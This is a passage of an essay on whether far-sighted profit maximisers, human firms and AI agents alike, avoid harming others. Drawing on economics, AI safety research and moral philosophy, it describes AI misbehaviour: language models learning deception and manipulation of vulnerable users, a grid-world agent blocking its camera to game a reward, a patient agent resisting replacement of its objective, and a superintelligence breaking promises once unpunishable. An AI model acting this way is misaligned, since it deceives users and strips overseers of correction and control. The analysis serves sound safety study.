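Companies may consider their corporate structure when weighing whether harm pays. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies in dirtier industries might have more layers for other reasons.

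Insurance could restore the incentive to be careful, but an agent with too few assets to cover the harm has little reason to buy it. For someone with $30,000 in assets, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses they would not have to pay without insurance. Shavell proves that an injurer who cares only about expected wealth, as a profit maximiser does, will buy no insurance if its assets are smaller than the damage it might cause.

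### Victims who cannot retaliate

Poor customers, like outsiders, have little power over a company's income. They can take their business elsewhere, but they spend so little that the seller may hardly notice. Where courts base damages on lost earnings, a company that injures them also pays less.

Future people cannot sue, vote or refuse to buy anything. A very patient agent might still protect them if it expected to sell to them or need their labour. But it would care about them only as far as they were useful, so it would have no reason to preserve a river they would have enjoyed for free.

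Even a patient owner can make the most money by harvesting a species to extinction. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, shows that this can be true "regardless of the discount rate", even for a sole owner with no rivals competing for the catch. It happens when the species needs some minimum population to survive and the initial stock is small enough. For a species with no such minimum, Cropper's result covers only owners whose discount rate exceeds the rate at which the species can grow, so a patient owner may still conserve it.

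### Late damage and growing power

When damage takes decades to appear, patience helps deter it, because a patient agent gives more weight to a distant fine. But the agent will count the fine only if it expects to be around to pay.

Cases under American toxic-waste law give an idea of how often that assumption fails. A 1980 statute makes polluters liable for clean-up costs even after a site has closed. The clean-up of Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, took 21 years and cost $400 million. Akey and Appel list three much larger claims, of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims. A far-sighted owner could pay the profits out to itself long before such a bill arrived.

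An agent may also become powerful enough to stop anyone from retaliating. It might capture its regulator, or become the only supplier of something people cannot do without. Suppose the company in the example could remove all risk of punishment with a single payment. It would then gain 10 million a year for ever, which is worth 100 million at a 10% discount rate and a billion at 1%. The patient company is honest for now, but it would pay ten times as much for impunity as the impatient one. Thompson's patient monopolist, which taxes people for ever instead of buying from them, already has such power.

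### What law can change

Lawmakers can respond by raising the discovery rate h and the fine F. In the version of the example where the business survives, harm stops being profitable if the fine rises from 300 million to 500 million or the discovery rate from 2% to about 3.3%. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued from their own results that penalties should be much greater for harm to outsiders, because reputation does so little to deter it.

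Higher fines can make up for weak detection only up to the amount a company can pay. If the practice were detected once in 200 years, the fine would have to be 2 billion, five times what the company's honest business is worth at a 10% discount rate. The company could not pay that, so inspectors and protection for whistleblowers would do more good than a larger fine.

Lawmakers can also deal with the shortage of assets directly. They can require people to own a minimum amount before doing something dangerous, a type of rule that Shavell (2005) analyses, or they can make insurance compulsory. In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to insure against damage that exceeded their assets. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes how violations of water protection rules by small drillers then fell noticeably, while those by large drillers hardly changed. In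 *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small firms also produced less, and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The insurers charged risky drillers more, so the drillers had to take account of damage they could previously have left to others.

The choice of liability rule also matters. Take a company with assets of 100 million that has a 2% chance each year of causing 300 million in damage. A precaution costing 1.5 million a year would halve that chance and so prevent 3 million in expected damage. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, but it can lose no more than its assets. The precaution therefore saves it only 1% of 100 million, or 1 million a year, and the company doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing if it took reasonable care, so the precaution saves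 it the full 2 million a year in expected liability and is worth buying. The negligence rule works only if the court can tell afterwards how careful the company was.

These remedies are a serious answer to the claim that harm pays, since most of the conditions above depend on the state of the law. But they protect people by changing what is profitable, and an agent that cared only about profit would support a stricter rule only if it hurt the agent's rivals more than the agent itself. Otherwise the agent would lobby against the rule, so somebody else has to want the change.

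### Byrnes on ruthless AI

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default make calculations like these about everything it does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) says he expects it to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, unless someone invents a way to prevent this.

The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who objects that almost no minds we know of are like that. Byrnes answers that an AI able to found and run innovative companies for years could not be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations of how it finds the right actions work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will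 bring them about.

Byrnes thinks that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and that they have picked up ordinary human decency the same way. But he argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. He thinks that either a different kind of AI will go further through consequentialism or developers will find a way to make language models more consequentialist, and he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases.

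His reason is that methods such as reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for results, reinforce whatever behaviour earns the reward. He calls these methods "ruthless-ifiers". A designer who wants an AI to believe that it is bad to lie may get one that believes it is "bad to get caught lying". In the test's terms, the designer meant to make every lie costly, but the agent has learned that a lie costs only h times F.

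The best reply is that capable agents need not be pure consequentialists. People make plans that span decades, yet most would not rob a friend even if they were sure the friend would never find out. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to our evolved social instincts. He hopes programmers will find an equivalent for AI, but says nobody yet knows how.

A commenter on the essay proposed training an AI to have a good character and repeating that training as it learns, and thought this more likely than not to work. Byrnes doubted that the good character would last. An AI that makes discoveries for years without human help needs some standard for telling good ideas from bad ones, and he expects training on that standard to eventually override the AI's initial niceness. The commenter replied that people often interpret new experience through their existing values, which can strengthen those values.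 Both were predicting how a future system would learn, and neither had a decisive argument.

*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* examines whether giving an AI moral rules, instead of outcomes to pursue, would make it safe. It concludes that moralities of this kind, which judge actions by duties and not only by results, are "no royal road to safe AI".

Even if character training works, it does not show that far-sighted profit maximisers avoid harmful policies. An agent that refuses to commit a profitable fraud because of its character is no longer maximising profit, so people would be safe with it because of its character rather than its foresight.

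### Promises to people who can no longer punish

People who can still switch off an AI might offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future that people would find wonderful. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people should refuse this bargain.

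First, they doubt that the AI would value keeping promises for its own sake. On their account, people evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation is useful among neighbours who deal with one another repeatedly. Natural selection could not easily produce a mind that kept promises only when its reputation was at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. They see no reason to expect AI training to produce the same dislike.

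Nor would a superintelligence have a practical reason to give up gains to avoid harming people. Once nobody could punish it, it would be in the last round of a repeated game, where cheating brings no later loss. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In the test's terms, the fine and the income at risk would both be zero.

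Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself in advance, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not tell a real commitment from a false one. They compare this to a used car that costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying it makes sense only if it has at least an 80% chance of working, and a dishonest salesman who sees that the buyer knows nothing about cars will offer a broken one.

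Agents that could see how each other makes decisions would not have this problem. Researchers wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might cooperate in a similar way. People cannot do this with a superintelligence, because they would have to predict its decisions from the internal structure of the young AI it grew from.

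Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, and that promises could bind a superintelligence if people learned to read AI minds well enough. Their argument is about promises that an AI must keep after it has become too powerful to punish. It has much less force against small exchanges that both sides complete before the next one begins, such as the contracts for computing time that Salib and Goldstein propose, made while courts can still enforce them.

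But small exchanges are weak evidence of what the AI would do later. A patient AI that expected to become too powerful for the courts to restrain would keep every one of those contracts until it had that power.

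## The case that wrong objectives and short-term incentives are to blame

Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about agents that calculate their interests correctly, but much of the harm that businesses do comes from ordinary short-term incentives. A buyer at the car company approves a weak part because the saving counts towards this year's bonus, and the lawsuits will come after he has changed jobs. His decision harms the company's owners as well as the people who drive its cars. People who blame short-term incentives have such cases in mind, and they want whoever makes the decision to care about later years.

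But suppose the buyer will stay for thirty years, and the company judges him only by how little it pays for parts. He still approves the weak part, because his objective leaves out safety. Commentators often call both short horizons and incomplete objectives short-termism, but more patience would not change what this buyer does.

The owners would want to correct his target, because a low bill for parts is a poor proxy for long-run profit. But profit can also leave out things that matter, such as the safety of pedestrians whom the company will never have to compensate, and owners who care only about profit have no reason to correct that. So the claim that bad targets are to blame could mean that managers pursue profit badly or that profit is the wrong thing to pursue. The claim supports trust in a far-sighted profit maximiser only if the first is mostly the problem.

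### Horizons that are too short

Listed companies commonly report their earnings every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts of them. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, describe what executives will sacrifice to match these forecasts, based on an autumn 2003 survey of 401 senior financial executives. Of these, 78% said they would give up some of their firm's value for smoother earnings. To hit an earnings target, 80% would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this somewhat reduced the firm's value.

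The researchers also asked the executives about a hypothetical firm whose capital costs 12% a year. The firm can start a project that returns 16% with no extra risk, but doing so would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. If the firm would still match the analysts' forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the project would make the firm miss the forecast by ten cents, the average fell to 59%. The share who were certain to go ahead fell from 45% to 18%, according to the fuller results in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005).

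Bonuses seem to explain less of this than one might expect. Only 40% of the executives agreed that their firms tried to hit targets so that employees would get bonuses, while more than three quarters mentioned managers' reputations outside the firm. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." A manager who expects to lose the job after a few bad quarters has a low δ however the firm structures bonuses, so paying bonuses over longer periods may not be enough to make managers patient.

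The survey records what executives said they would do, and only about a tenth of those approached replied. Many of them also thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because a small miss can cause a steep fall in the share price. More importantly, the value they were prepared to sacrifice belonged to shareholders. Skimping on maintenance might injure somebody, but postponing a profitable project might hurt nobody outside the firm. The survey is therefore good evidence that managers stray from long-run profit, but weak evidence that they would treat people better if they didn't. Only field evidence on companies' conduct can show whether they would.

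Developers can give an AI agent a short horizon by accident. In reinforcement learning, they usually train an agent in finite runs called episodes and count only the reward it earns before each episode ends. For example, suppose an agent learns to run a shop in 30-day episodes. Selling shoddy goods earns it an extra 5 a day, but each day's sales lead to 8 in refunds 40 days later. The shoddy goods earn an extra 150 per episode, which ends before any refunds are due. In a 365-day episode, they would earn an extra 1,825 but cost 2,600 in refunds, so training would discourage them. Simulated shops that run for a year, like the one in Vending-Bench 2, can at least expose such habits.

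### Objectives that leave something out

In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention the case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* while explaining how rewards for measurable results can backfire even when nobody cheats. In the main version of their model, an employer wants several things from a worker, who finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker moves effort to it from the others.

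Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage works eight hours a day and is content to divide them equally between tested skills and creative thinking, as the school asks. A bonus for test scores gives her a reason to spend all eight on tested skills, since every hour of creative thinking now lowers her bonus. The bonus should be weaker when the neglected work is harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the job and the worker responds strongly to pay.

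Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad things can get when a powerful agent pursues an incomplete objective indefinitely. In their model, people care about several goods, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, as a teacher's hours are, so getting more of one good eventually requires giving up some of another.

Two goods are enough to show the problem. A website can produce advertising revenue, A, and well-being for its users, W, each measured as a change from a balanced arrangement. People's attention is limited, so A + W cannot exceed 0. Let the total value of an outcome be

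U = 10 − 2^(−A) − 2^(−W).

More of either good is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and a shortage of either does more and more damage as it grows. The site starts with too little revenue, and its engineers tell a program to maximise A.

| Revenue, A | Well-being, W | Total value, U |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 5.75 |
| 4 | −4 | −6.1 |
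| 6 | −6 | −54 |

The program does some good at first. Once A passes 0, it does harm that grows without limit, even though the number it is maximising goes up at every step. Engineers who judged the program by its early results would think it was a success.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens under quite general conditions. For any level of value u, however low, an agent that pushes its incomplete objective as far as it will go ends up with a total value no higher than u if two conditions hold. First, the outcomes that are both possible and worth at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes the outcome either impossible or worth less than u. Second, at least one good missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough.

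The proof starts with the outcome that scores highest on the agent's objective among those worth at least u. The agent could score slightly higher by taking a little more from the good its objective omits. The resulting outcome must be worth less than u, because no outcome worth at least u scores higher than the first. An agent that keeps raising its score will therefore eventually end up with an outcome worth less than u.

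The result depends on how far the missing good can fall. If users' well-being could not drop below −2, because unhappy users would leave or a regulator would step in, the value in the example would never fall below its starting level of 5.75. Real companies also run into obstacles long before they reach any mathematical limit. One concern in NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was how far the paper's results apply to current real-world settings.

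Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could leave unchanged every good that its objective omits, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the example this would prevent all harm but also any improvement, because revenue can rise only if well-being falls. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. The engineers would let the program raise A to 0 and then stop the program. Revising the objective works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not prevent the revisions.

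### Profit as a broader objective

Another way to fix a narrow target is to broaden it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that strong incentives do less damage when the worker owns the equipment, since the worker then bears any loss in its value. For example, a taxi driver who owns the car has a reason to look after the engine.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this idea to AI. A system that tags photographs on a social network will always have an incomplete objective, so its designers might also reward it for the size of the network, for advertising revenue or for avoiding bad publicity. Google's software once tagged black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures. A system that served the company's long-run profit would have had a stronger reason to avoid this mistake than one trained to match labels to pictures, which might treat it as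 one error among many.

The case against bad proxies helps the optimists most when the harm that a narrow target causes eventually costs the company money, because an agent that pursued long-run profit directly would avoid that harm. But such an agent would still have no reason to avoid harm that falls only on others, just as a taxi driver who owns the car has no financial reason to care about its exhaust fumes.

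### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members, who compared two messages at a time, explained their thoughts and chose one.

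El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they kept the message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it, and trained the model to produce more like them. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict what the audience would think of each message. They matched each trained model against its untrained version, used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content, and checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

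In the table below, the gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of wins exceeded 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages with the problem before and after training.

| Task | Model and method | Gain | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
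| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Votes | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Engagement | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Engagement | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten cases, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which was not in the product description. The audience's tastes were at least somewhat realistic, since people preferred pitches by the Llama model trained with text feedback to those by the untrained version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

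El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was because they combine results from different training runs and models. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training run with that gain produced only 5.7% more misrepresentation. They also pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's figures for disinformation and populist rhetoric. The base rates were low, so Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five more misleading pitches per thousand. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

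Qwen's sales pitches are an awkward case for both optimists and critics. Misrepresentation rose while sales hardly changed, so the extra deception earned almost nothing. A competent profit maximiser would have dropped it if it carried any risk.

Short horizons and incomplete objectives both contributed to these results. The simulated customer chose a pitch but never received the product, so no one could return the watch case after discovering it wasn't silicone. A longer simulation, with refunds and reviews, might have trained the model not to tell that lie. It would be less likely to discourage a campaign statement that wins votes by stirring up hostility, because much of the damage falls on people other than the candidate.

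### People who prefer a vague goal

The engineers in the website example would presumably correct the objective once they saw its effects, but some people would rather leave an objective vague. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people watch ten die rolls in private and report the results. People earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the results themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

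| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Machine with chosen training data | about 50% |
| Machine with a goal dial | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's dislike of seeing themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has only stated a preference.

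The researchers also let people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked for more when the agent was a language model than when it was a person. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, even though the people could earn a bonus by complying. In a similar game about tax evasion, the figures were 61% and 26%.

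The sums were tiny and the language models are outdated, so the rates of compliance may not hold for current models. The dial result did not depend on a language model. It suggests that an owner who tells an agent to maximise profit may get, and quietly welcome, conduct the owner would not have explicitly ordered. Such an owner would feel little urgency to write a better objective.

### How patience can make a bad objective worse

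A longer horizon would help the shop agent whose refunds arrive too late. But it can make an agent with an incomplete objective behave worse, because slow and indirect methods become worthwhile.

Consider a program that recommends news and earns one point for each minute a user spends reading. One user reads varied news for 5 minutes a day. If the program showed her only angry political stories, she would read for 3 minutes a day for the first 20 days, then acquire a taste for them and read for 8. A program that looks one day ahead shows her varied news. Over a year, varied news earns 1,825 points and the angry stories earn 20 × 3 + 345 × 8 = 2,820, so a program that looks a year ahead shows her the angry stories to change what she likes.

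Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this danger in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users. In one comparison, a recommender with no penalty for shifting preferences scored 7.49 when judged by its users' preferences at the time, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they had started with. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty therefore lowered the score based on users' preferences at the time by about 30%, a drop that a company whose revenue depends on engagement would notice.

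It is hard to say which changes in taste should be penalised, since people often welcome new tastes, such as a liking for opera. Carroll and colleagues compared users' preferences with their initial preferences and with those they would have developed under random recommendations, but neither is obviously what a person ought to want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) later found a similar problem in chatbots. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest.

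Patience also gives an agent a reason to protect its own position. Suppose an agent earns 10 a month by its current objective, and its developers plan to replace that objective next month. It could prevent the change at a cost of 50 now. If the change would reduce its later earnings, as measured by the current objective, to nothing, resistance pays when

10δ/(1 − δ) > 50,

which means a monthly δ above about 0.83. The impatient agent lets the developers go ahead, and the patient one resists. This undermines the remedy of regular revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, since the agents with most to lose from a revision are the ones that look furthest ahead.

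### The case for short horizons

Some researchers conclude that developers should keep agents' planning horizons short. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that a sufficiently capable agent, trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods, would have an incentive to take control of its own rewards and keep people from interfering. Safety tests might not reveal this, because the agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They proposed that governments forbid developers from building such agents.

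A short horizon on its own would bring back the problem of the shop that sells shoddy goods. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. They reward the agent at each step for the immediate result and for how well an overseer thinks the step will turn out in the long run. Later results never affect the reward for an earlier step, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick now to get more reward later.

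In one of their tests, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push a single box into a hole, but it earned a reward for every box. A camera would end the task once it detected a box in the hole. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera first and then push in more boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one box, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and the overseer did not approve of it.

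The drawback is that the agent can be only about as far-sighted as its overseer. A chess program trained in this way would not learn to make a sacrifice whose point the overseer could not see, even if the sacrifice won the game twenty moves later. A firm using such an agent would pass up any strategy its managers did not understand, and might lose out to a less careful rival. The method also does not prevent harmful acts that bring an immediate benefit.

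This proposal is awkward for the optimistic view of profit maximisers. In the repeated swaps of sealed crates, a firm stays honest because it is patient. Cohen and colleagues want to make capable agents short-sighted, because patience also makes seizing control worthwhile. The two arguments are consistent, because the first is about agents whose partners can punish them and the second is about agents that might escape punishment altogether.

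### Constraints on actions

An agent's objective can include limits on its actions as well as profit. Suppose a trading agent works out what a pure profit maximiser would do, then makes that trade if it is legal and no trade otherwise. It can be as clever as any rival within the law. Chess programs already work somewhat like this. They are far better than any person at choosing among legal moves, and bribing the opponent is not among the moves they can choose.

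A fine keeps a profit-seeking carmaker honest only if discovery is likely enough. If the carmaker's objective includes a constraint against hiding defects, neither the chance of discovery nor the size of the fine matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that employers should restrict a worker's outside activities most when performance in the main job is hardest to measure. By the same reasoning, the harder it is to measure the harm an agent might do, the more sense it makes to limit its actions directly instead of adjusting its rewards.

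It is harder to train an agent to respect the law than to make money. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was fraudulent. Developers might train a profit-seeking agent first and then train another to copy only its acceptable actions. That could roughly double the cost of training, and it assumes the first agent is safe to build and that somebody can tell which actions are acceptable.

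The wording of the limits matters too. When Köbis and colleagues tried to stop language models from cheating at dice, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. But an explicit ban covers only the harms someone has foreseen, and an agent looking for the most profitable permitted action will tend to find harms the ban doesn't cover. For example, a carmaker's agent that is forbidden to hide known defects could save money by no longer testing for defects.

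## The case that self-interest, properly reasoned, leads to morality

A carmaker has a reason to look for gaps in rules that somebody else sets for it. It would have less reason if it had worked out that the rules served its own goals and had adopted them itself. Several philosophers have argued that anyone who thinks carefully enough about their own interests will adopt moral rules for this reason. If they are right, a profit maximiser that reasoned well would disclose its defects even where nobody could catch it hiding them, and it would not need to start with a conscience.

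### Gyges, the Foole and the sensible knave

The classic statement of the problem is in Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that people accept laws only because most of them cannot wrong others without risking being wronged themselves. Someone with the ring runs no such risk, so he has no reason to accept the laws.

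Glaucon and his brother Adeimantus then make the challenge harder by asking Socrates to show that a just person whom everyone believes to be unjust is still better off than an unjust person with a perfect reputation. Socrates therefore cannot rely on how customers, courts or neighbours treat the just and the unjust. He answers that injustice corrupts the soul, and that nothing worse can happen to a person. This may be true of people, but it gives an agent that wants only money no reason to be just.

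Thomas Hobbes looked for a more worldly answer in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a sceptic he calls the Foole holds that it is reasonable to keep or break an agreement, whichever brings more benefit. The difficult case is when the other party has already done its share, because keeping your word then means giving something up for no apparent return.

Hobbes replies that nobody can survive without allies for defence, and that allies who find out a man thinks it reasonable to deceive them will throw him out. If they keep him, they do so by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on other people's mistakes. Even if he gets away with it, the deception was still unreasonable, because he could not count on it succeeding. Hobbes also points out that a man who takes a throne by treachery teaches others how to take it from him.

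This argument works well against a Foole who announces his policy but less well against one who keeps it secret. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Robson (2015) quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's objection that breaking an agreement is rational if the gain is large enough and discovery unlikely enough. A company makes the same comparison when it decides what to do about a hidden defect.

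Robson tries to defend Hobbes by counting guilt among the harms of betrayal to the betrayer. A person feels the most guilt over his first betrayals. As the guilt fades, he betrays people more often, and the small risks of discovery add up. If each betrayal has a 2% chance of discovery, someone who commits fifty has a 64% chance of being found out at least once. This is a fair warning to people who have a conscience and hope to wear it down. But a Foole who never felt guilt would not face this escalation, and could choose his betrayals one at a time.

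David Hume conceded more than Hobbes did. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he maintains that self-interest recommends virtue almost everywhere, with the possible exception of justice, which for him mainly means respecting property and keeping promises. A "sensible knave" may think that an occasional fraud would make him much richer without noticeably weakening society, so he would follow the general rule of honesty but take advantage of all the exceptions.

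Hume admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will struggle to find a satisfying one. He still argues that decent people dislike treachery too much for money to outweigh it, and that they value being able to look back calmly on what they have done. He adds that knaves who intend to cheat in moderation meet a large temptation, give in, and lose everyone's trust for good, and that even those who succeed have traded their character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

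Of these, only the warning about temptation appeals to something the knave already cares about, and it depends on his having poor self-control. An agent with accurate forecasts would be better than most people at resisting the large temptation. In *Hume*, Millican accepts that some people may be beyond persuasion but denies that this damages Hume's theory, which explains morality by feelings that most people have. He adds that parents who want their children to be happy have excellent reason to bring them up to care sincerely about others. This gives the knave himself no reason to be moral, since he has already been brought up.

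### Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole

Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, uses repeated games to test how much of Hobbes's reply holds. In his model, members of a community repeatedly make agreements with one another. Each party gets 1 if both perform and 0 if neither does, while someone who cheats a partner who performs gets 1 + g. If everyone deals honestly with people who have clean records and refuses to perform for known cheats, a patient Foole does better to be honest, for the same reason as the two firms with their crates.

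For this to work, people have to know who the cheats are, and gossip may not be enough. In an earlier computer model, Vanderschraaf found that cheats who blacklisted their own victims did better than honest traders, because the honest traders began punishing innocent people. Lenders deal with this problem by paying credit bureaus to keep reliable records.

Another difficulty arises if everyone knows that nobody will live to make more than a million agreements, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Nobody has a reason to honour the last possible agreement, since no others can follow it. But then nobody has a reason to honour the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agreement, back to the first.

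Vanderschraaf then gives the Foole the shepherd's ring and the added power to look like someone else. The Foole can make an agreement in a neighbour's name, collect the goods and vanish, leaving the community to punish the neighbour. Real thieves do much the same with stolen credit card numbers.

Even this Foole has something to fear if the ring might stop working. Suppose, for simplicity, that he cheats in every period and that nobody ever performs for him again once people find him out. He is then in the same position as the company that goes out of business once someone discovers its harmful practice, except that he pays no fine. If cheating adds a fraction g to his income and his discount rate is r, honesty is at least as good for him when the chance of exposure in each period is gr or more. With g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 1% per period, a 0.5% chance of exposure in each period is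 enough to keep him honest. A patient Foole therefore gains from cheating only if the ring is very reliable. But this result assumes that exposure ends all his dealings, and the British companies in the study of fines and reputation lost far less than that.

For the case where the ring never fails, Vanderschraaf relies on indirect punishment. A victim who cannot tell who cheated him may lose patience and stop performing for anyone. The people he then lets down may do the same, until the Foole has nobody left to cheat. If every victim reacted this way, the number of disillusioned people would roughly double each round, and cooperation in a town of a million could collapse in little more than 20 rounds. If only one victim in ten did, the number would grow by about 10% a round at first, and the collapse would take at least 145 rounds. A carmaker that hides a defect runs a similar risk if unexplained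 crashes put people off cars altogether.

Vanderschraaf calls both replies inconclusive, because the Foole has no guarantee that people will be so unforgiving. A community this unforgiving would also be fragile, since a single honest mistake could start the same collapse. Neither kind of punishment protects people whose cooperation the Foole doesn't need.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Hobbes's reply to the fool can also be read as being about what sort of person to become. Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, reads it as an unfinished argument that it is sometimes prudent to stop oneself from being fully prudent later. David Gauthier built a moral theory on a similar idea.

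In 1967, Gauthier wrote that nobody who needs a non-moral reason for being moral can have one. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he says that he was wrong. His egoist tries to get as much as possible of whatever he values, whether happiness, money or anything else, so the argument should apply to a profit maximiser too.

Gauthier accepts that egoists would need no morality in a perfectly competitive market, because if each pursued his own gain, nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But most of life is not like that. Suppose ten people can each pay $5 towards something they all share, such as cleaner air, and each $5 gives every one of the ten a benefit worth $1. If everyone pays, each receives $10 of benefit for $5. But anyone who keeps his $5 loses only $1 of benefit, so he is $4 better off whatever the others do. If all ten are egoists, nobody pays and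 they all miss out on the benefit.

Gauthier thinks it is too quick to say that these egoists defeat themselves. Each has done the best he can, given what the others do, and would only lose by changing alone. Showing that the group would do better if everyone changed does not give any single member a reason to change.

Gauthier's own argument depends on how a person's way of choosing affects the opportunities she gets. A straightforward maximiser, in his terms, always takes the most rewarding option available. A constrained maximiser, the central figure of his *Morals by agreement* (1986), cooperates on fair terms with people she expects to do the same, and pursues her own interest with anyone else.

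If the firms swapping sealed crates can see how their partners are disposed, two constrained maximisers trade honestly and get 3 each. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from everybody, because no constrained maximiser will send him sound parts. A constrained maximiser also gets 1 when she meets him, so she sometimes does better than he does and never does worse.

This argument applies even to two people who meet only once, as long as each can tell how the other is disposed to act, so it does not depend on reputation. It also requires a real sacrifice from the constrained maximiser. When she packs her crate, she expects sound parts from her partner and could get 5 by sending junk, but she sends sound parts and gets 3. Gauthier calls adopting this disposition "the egoist's last act as an egoist", since she adopts it for selfish reasons but no longer chooses selfishly once she has it.

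### How often constrained maximisers must recognise one another

Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions with some accuracy but not with certainty. The question is how much accuracy his argument requires.

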